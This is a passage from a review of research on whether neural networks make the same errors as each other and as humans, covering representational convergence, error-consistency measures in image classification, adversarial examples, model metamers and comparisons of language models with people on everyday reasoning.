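Networks with identical representations could still make different errors, because they may turn those representations into answers differently. If two networks both represent the colour and shape of the red circle, one can base its answer on colour and the other on shape.

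If networks converge on an accurate model of reality, their errors should disappear, but if they converge on the same distortion, they keep the resulting errors and may come to share more of them. Huh and colleagues expect larger models to hallucinate less, provided the training data are complete and varied enough. They also expect larger models to reproduce the biases in their data more accurately instead of exaggerating them, so convergence would not remove a bias that the data contain.

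*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found evidence of both kinds of convergence in 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. On materials similar to those used in training, the best models had similar representations, while the weaker models' representations differed. On very different molecules, nearly all the models had similar representations that contained little information. One model's errors in predicting energy were also larger on these molecules. The representations of these molecules were similar in overall layout, but they matched less closely in which items were near neighbours than the representations of familiar materials did. Across the study, training data influenced the representations more than architecture did.

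*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 16 language models on 800 questions. The models' representations, measured by CKA, were more alike on hard questions (0.897), which at most 4 of 14 models answered correctly, than on easy ones (0.830), which at least 10 answered correctly. Mathematics was the exception, with 0.76 for hard questions and 0.89 for easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work in similar ways.

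They also split each model's layers at the point where a simple classifier could first predict better than chance whether the model's answer would be right. Similarity between models was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. They conclude that models encode questions similarly but reason about them differently. Pairs of models that gave different answers had more similar representations (0.951) than pairs that gave the same answer (0.906).

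These CKA scores lack the correction for model size, and each group of questions was small, so the absolute values are probably too high. Untrained models scored 0.864 and trained ones 0.612, which suggests that much of the similarity comes from the architecture. The difference between hard and easy questions is more reliable, because the two groups were of similar size and neighbour overlap showed the same pattern. Differences in group size make the comparison between same and different answers less reliable, because CKA tends to be higher for small groups.

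*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) is the most direct test. It compares image classifiers adversarially trained at different strengths. On ImageNet, more robust networks had more similar representations just before the final step, by several measures, but gave the same answer less often. Robust networks are less accurate, which leaves more room for disagreement, but these networks disagreed much more than their differences in accuracy required.

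Klabunde and colleagues traced the disagreement to the final step, which turns the representation into a class. Retraining only that step made the networks' answers more alike. On two smaller collections, the link between robustness and similar representations was much less clear. Similar representations may therefore allow shared errors without making them likely, and a developer who wants a second model to check the first will learn more by comparing their answers than their representations.

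## Do humans make the same errors as artificial networks?

People also learn from examples and discard detail, but they differ from artificial networks in hardware, experience and objectives. If errors come from learning itself, people and networks should make many of the same ones. If networks mostly share errors with each other and not with people, the cause is more likely something networks have in common, such as their designs or training data.

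### Error consistency

In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) compared people and image networks on individual pictures. They used error consistency, written κ, the measure that Goel and colleagues later changed to suit language models. It compares how often two observers match, by being both right or both wrong, with how often they would match by chance. For observers with accuracies p₁ and p₂, the share expected by chance is

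expected matches = p₁ × p₂ + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂)

Two observers match on a picture if both are right or both are wrong, even if their wrong answers differ. If each is right 80% of the time, they would both be right on 64% of the pictures by chance and both wrong on 4%, so they would match on 68%. If they actually match on 84%, they exceed chance by 16 of a possible 32 percentage points, so κ is 0.5. Both are then wrong on 12% of the pictures, three times the share expected by chance. A κ of 0 means chance agreement, and a negative κ means the observers share fewer errors than expected by chance.

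Geirhos and colleagues applied this to the pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, counting the shape as the right answer:

| Observers compared | Average κ |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
| A person and AlexNet | 0.080 |
| A person and ResNet-50 | 0.068 |
| A person and CORnet-S | 0.066 |
| ResNet-50 and CORnet-S | 0.711 |

Although CORnet-S is a recurrent network modelled on the primate visual system, it made almost the same errors as an ordinary ResNet-50. Sixteen standard convolutional networks also agreed with one another more than people did, both on these pictures and on outlines and silhouettes.

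However, the gap in accuracy limits how high κ can be. ResNet-50 chose the shape for only 18% of the pictures, while people chose it for 78% on average. Two observers with those accuracies can both be right or both be wrong on at most about 40% of the pictures, and would be on 32% by chance, so κ cannot exceed about 0.12. ResNet-50's 0.068 is more than half of that maximum. The networks' agreement with people is low partly because the networks made so many more errors. Geirhos and colleagues also tested ordinary photographs, on which people and networks were both about 96% accurate. They still found a large difference, and the more accurate networks agreed with people less, but only two people took that test.

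### A partial narrowing

A later and larger study, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021), compared 52 models with 90 people on 17 sets of altered pictures. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second, followed by a pattern that limited how long their brains could keep processing the picture. The best models, most of which had trained on far more pictures than ImageNet contains, were at least as accurate as people on most of the sets.

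People were still more accurate than the models on five sets: sketches, outlines, silhouettes, blurred pictures, and pictures with conflicting shape and texture. On these sets, the more accurate models also made more human-like errors, and on sketches, some models agreed with people more than with standard networks. On the other 12 sets, the more accurate models did not make more human-like errors. The limit on κ may explain part of this difference, because a model that improves on the first five sets comes closer to human accuracy, which raises the highest κ it can reach.

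Geirhos and colleagues also tested why networks agree so much with each other. They compared a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with four other networks:

| Compared with the ResNet-50 | Sketches | Outlines | Silhouettes | Conflicting shape and texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, same training data | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Small vision transformer, same training data | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
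| ResNet-50 trained on repainted pictures | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| Network limited to small patches, same training data | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.44 |

Changing the training data reduced agreement more than switching to VGG-16 or a vision transformer did, although the difference was tiny for silhouettes. This suggests that networks resemble each other largely because they learn from the same pictures. But the network limited to small patches also made different errors despite having the same training data, so restricting what a network can use matters too. People differ from all these networks in both training data and design, so comparing people with them can't show which difference matters more.

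### New distortions

Blurred and noisy pictures are common on the web, so newer models may have trained on distortions like those in the older tests. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) uses six distortions that should be very rare online. One rebuilds a picture as a mosaic of other photographs, and another covers most of it with small patches from unrelated pictures. Averaged over the six distortions, the best model was right 67.5% of the time and the best people 55.2%.

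Despite this accuracy, the models did not make especially human-like errors. Their κ with people ranged from 0.15 to 0.45 in the paper's graph, though its main text gives 0 to 0.4. Li and colleagues conclude that the models succeed by using different information than people do, probably including bits of background visible between the patches.

That conclusion is harder to assess because the experiment showed each picture to only one person, so it could not measure how often people agree with each other. In the 2020 experiment, the average κ between two people was 0.331. Compared with that, 0.45 would be high, but the two experiments used different pictures, and agreement between people varies with the kind of picture.

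### How severe is the distortion?

Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, divided each model's agreement with people by people's agreement with each other. They used the human answers from the 2021 study and sorted 65 combinations of distortion and strength by how far people's accuracy fell below its level on undistorted pictures. This produced four groups, ranging from little or no effect to distortions so severe that people were guessing. For the two middle groups, they calculated

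(agreement between model and person) / (agreement between two people)

Agreement here is the average of κ and how often two observers give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. If that average is 0.2 between a model and a person and 0.4 between two people, the ratio is 0.5.

Under moderate distortion, convolutional networks made more human-like errors than vision transformers. Under severe distortion, vision transformers made the more human-like errors, and with heavy blur or noise the convolutional networks' κ with people was close to zero. Models trained on pictures together with text, such as CLIP, were among the most human-like in both groups. No model agreed with people nearly as much as two people agreed with each other.

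A single overall score would hide this reversal, so a claim that one design sees more like people than another needs to specify the conditions. The result doesn't establish that design is the cause, because the families also differ in their training data. People's errors also change with the severity of the distortion. When it is moderate, people tend to fail on the same pictures and often give the same wrong answers, as if the damage made a picture look like a particular other object. Their errors have less in common when the distortion is severe.

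People also have biases that networks don't seem to learn. In *A Rigorous Behavior Assessment of CNNs Using a Data-Domain Sampling Regime*, Jiang, Chao and colleagues (2025) asked 113 people and 800 convolutional networks what percentage one bar in a chart was of another. Earlier experiments had shown that people judge this more accurately when both bars start from the same baseline. A shared baseline made little difference to the networks, whose errors depended mostly on how far the test values were from their training values.

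### Pictures made to fool networks

Adversarial examples have a slight effect on people, although people usually still recognise the original object when networks do not. In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues altered pictures to fool several networks at once and showed them to people for less than a tenth of a second. When people had to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog, the alterations shifted their choices towards the attack's target class. Turning the same alterations upside down removed this effect, so it did not come from a general loss of picture quality.

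Very short exposure might have caused the effect by giving people no time to look again. Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) therefore removed the time limit. They showed people two altered copies of one picture, such as a vase, and asked which looked more like a cat. More often than chance, people chose the copy that networks classified as a cat, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 of the 255 brightness levels. The researchers attribute this to statistical patterns in natural images that affect both people and networks, rather than to details of network design.

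This supports the view of Ilyas and colleagues that adversarial changes contain real information about the classes, but it is weak evidence of a shared error. Participants had to choose between two nearly identical pictures, so a very slight impression could decide their answer, and they would still have called both pictures a vase.

Feather and colleagues (2023) found a much larger difference by looking for changes that don't affect a network's response. Starting from noise, they adjusted a picture or sound until a network's internal state at a chosen layer matched its state for a real one. They called these model metamers, after the term for colours that look identical but consist of different mixtures of light. The network responds to a metamer as it does to the original, but people often could not recognise metamers made from late layers at all. Adversarial training made metamers easier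 for people to recognise, but people still recognised them less well than the networks did.

Other networks often failed to recognise the metamers too. Each network therefore seems insensitive to some differences that affect recognition in people and other networks. Networks that agree closely on sketches and silhouettes can still have failures on stranger inputs that other networks don't share.

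### Everyday reasoning

Researchers have compared language models with people less often, and two studies from 2026 got contrasting results. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 models short descriptions of everyday events, each with two possible endings. In one, stew is on a table, someone turns on the stove, and the stew gets either warmer or colder. The right answer is "colder", because the stew is not on the stove, but fewer than 1% of people chose it. When the description mentioned coffee instead of stew, 79% were right.

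The same kinds of change affected people and models. Both did well when the soup was on the stove and badly when it was on the table. Both also handled north and south better when the landmark was a distant city than when it was a painting nearby. Across the 22 combinations of topic and question format, one Gemma model's results had a correlation of 0.89 with people's accuracy. This model fitted people best, so the figure is higher than for a typical model. On a set of questions that differed only in irrelevant details, its correlation with people was 0.40.

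In a second group of 70 people, those who had missed a question were much more likely to miss it again later, and some gave reasons for believing their wrong answer, so people's mistakes were not just lapses of attention.

Studdiford and Lupyan then disabled selected attention heads, the components that carry information between words in a transformer. Disabling the heads most sensitive to the objects mentioned, such as a painting or a mountain, reduced the model's resemblance to people more than disabling those most sensitive to the relation between the objects, such as north or south. The human-like errors therefore depend on how the model processes specific content. Studdiford and Lupyan argue that people also reason largely by matching familiar patterns, but nobody can test this by running the same experiment on a person.

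### Simple questions that models fail

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) is a test of elementary questions about text and pictures. Its comparison of people with 18 recent models found that they had trouble with different categories:

| Category | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and following procedures | 76% | 98% |
| Vision | 84% | 83% |

Across 19 narrower categories, the rankings of human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the easiest categories for people and the hardest for models.

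The models also tended to fail on the same questions as each other. The questions came in groups of four close variants. In groups where at least three models failed, the variant with the most failures accounted for 61% of them on average, compared with the 43% expected if each model had failed on a random variant. In one group, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. Some of these variants may be harder for people too, but people answered only the original question in each group.

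How the researchers chose questions could exaggerate the contrast between models and people. They kept a question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four attempts. Models rarely fail at logical deduction, so the writers may have needed unusually tricky questions in that category, which would also be harder for people, while questions about counting objects could stay simple. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that all the questions were written to make models fail. People and the 18 models also answered different but overlapping sets of questions, though the five models used during writing showed the same order of categories on the full set that people answered.

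*Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) describes a case in which the choice of test images affected the result. Ullman and colleagues cropped or blurred pictures step by step until most people could no longer recognise them. The last small step reduced people's accuracy by 71 percentage points but that of computer vision algorithms by only 14. In a later experiment that used a machine's failures to select the crops, a network's accuracy dropped much more than people's.

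The two language-model studies contradict each other less than they seem to. Studdiford and Lupyan used only text, while 73% of the wrong answers in Kelly and colleagues' test came from misperceiving pictures. They also found some of the same weaknesses. Three of four people named a real treaty when Kelly and colleagues asked about an event that never happened, and models sometimes accepted false premises too. In the everyday-reasoning study, the most accurate models, DeepSeek-R1 (90%) and GPT-5.2 (87%), resembled people less because they avoided mistakes that people often made.

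### Similar learning or human text?

Language models could make human-like errors because they learn in a similar way to people, or because they learn from text that people wrote. If most stories that mention stew and a stove involve heating the stew, a model could learn to expect that whatever its inductive bias. It could also copy mistakes in the text. McCoy and colleagues' finding that models favour probable text is consistent with both explanations.

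Studdiford and Lupyan tested whether simple patterns in text explain the resemblance, using the frequency of three-word sequences and the probabilities that GPT-2 assigns to the text. After controlling for both, they found that the models still predicted people's accuracy. But large models learn much richer patterns, so the test does not rule out human text as the cause. Studdiford and Lupyan suggest instead that matching familiar patterns suits everyday problems, where details usually matter, so both people and models come to rely on it.

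Image networks provide some evidence that a network can share human errors without learning from human text. Networks trained only on labelled photographs share with people a slight sensitivity to adversarial changes. However, people took the photographs and chose the labels, so these networks still learned from data that people had shaped. Training on captions also does not guarantee human-like vision. CLIP was the most human-like of the models trained on large collections in 2021, but Geirhos and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 trained in the same way coped badly with altered pictures.

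A more direct test would be to train two language models of the same design, one on human text and the other on descriptions of events from a physics simulator. The simulated events would have to include stew on tables as often as stew on stoves. If the second model still predicted that the stew on the table would get warmer, human text could not be the explanation.
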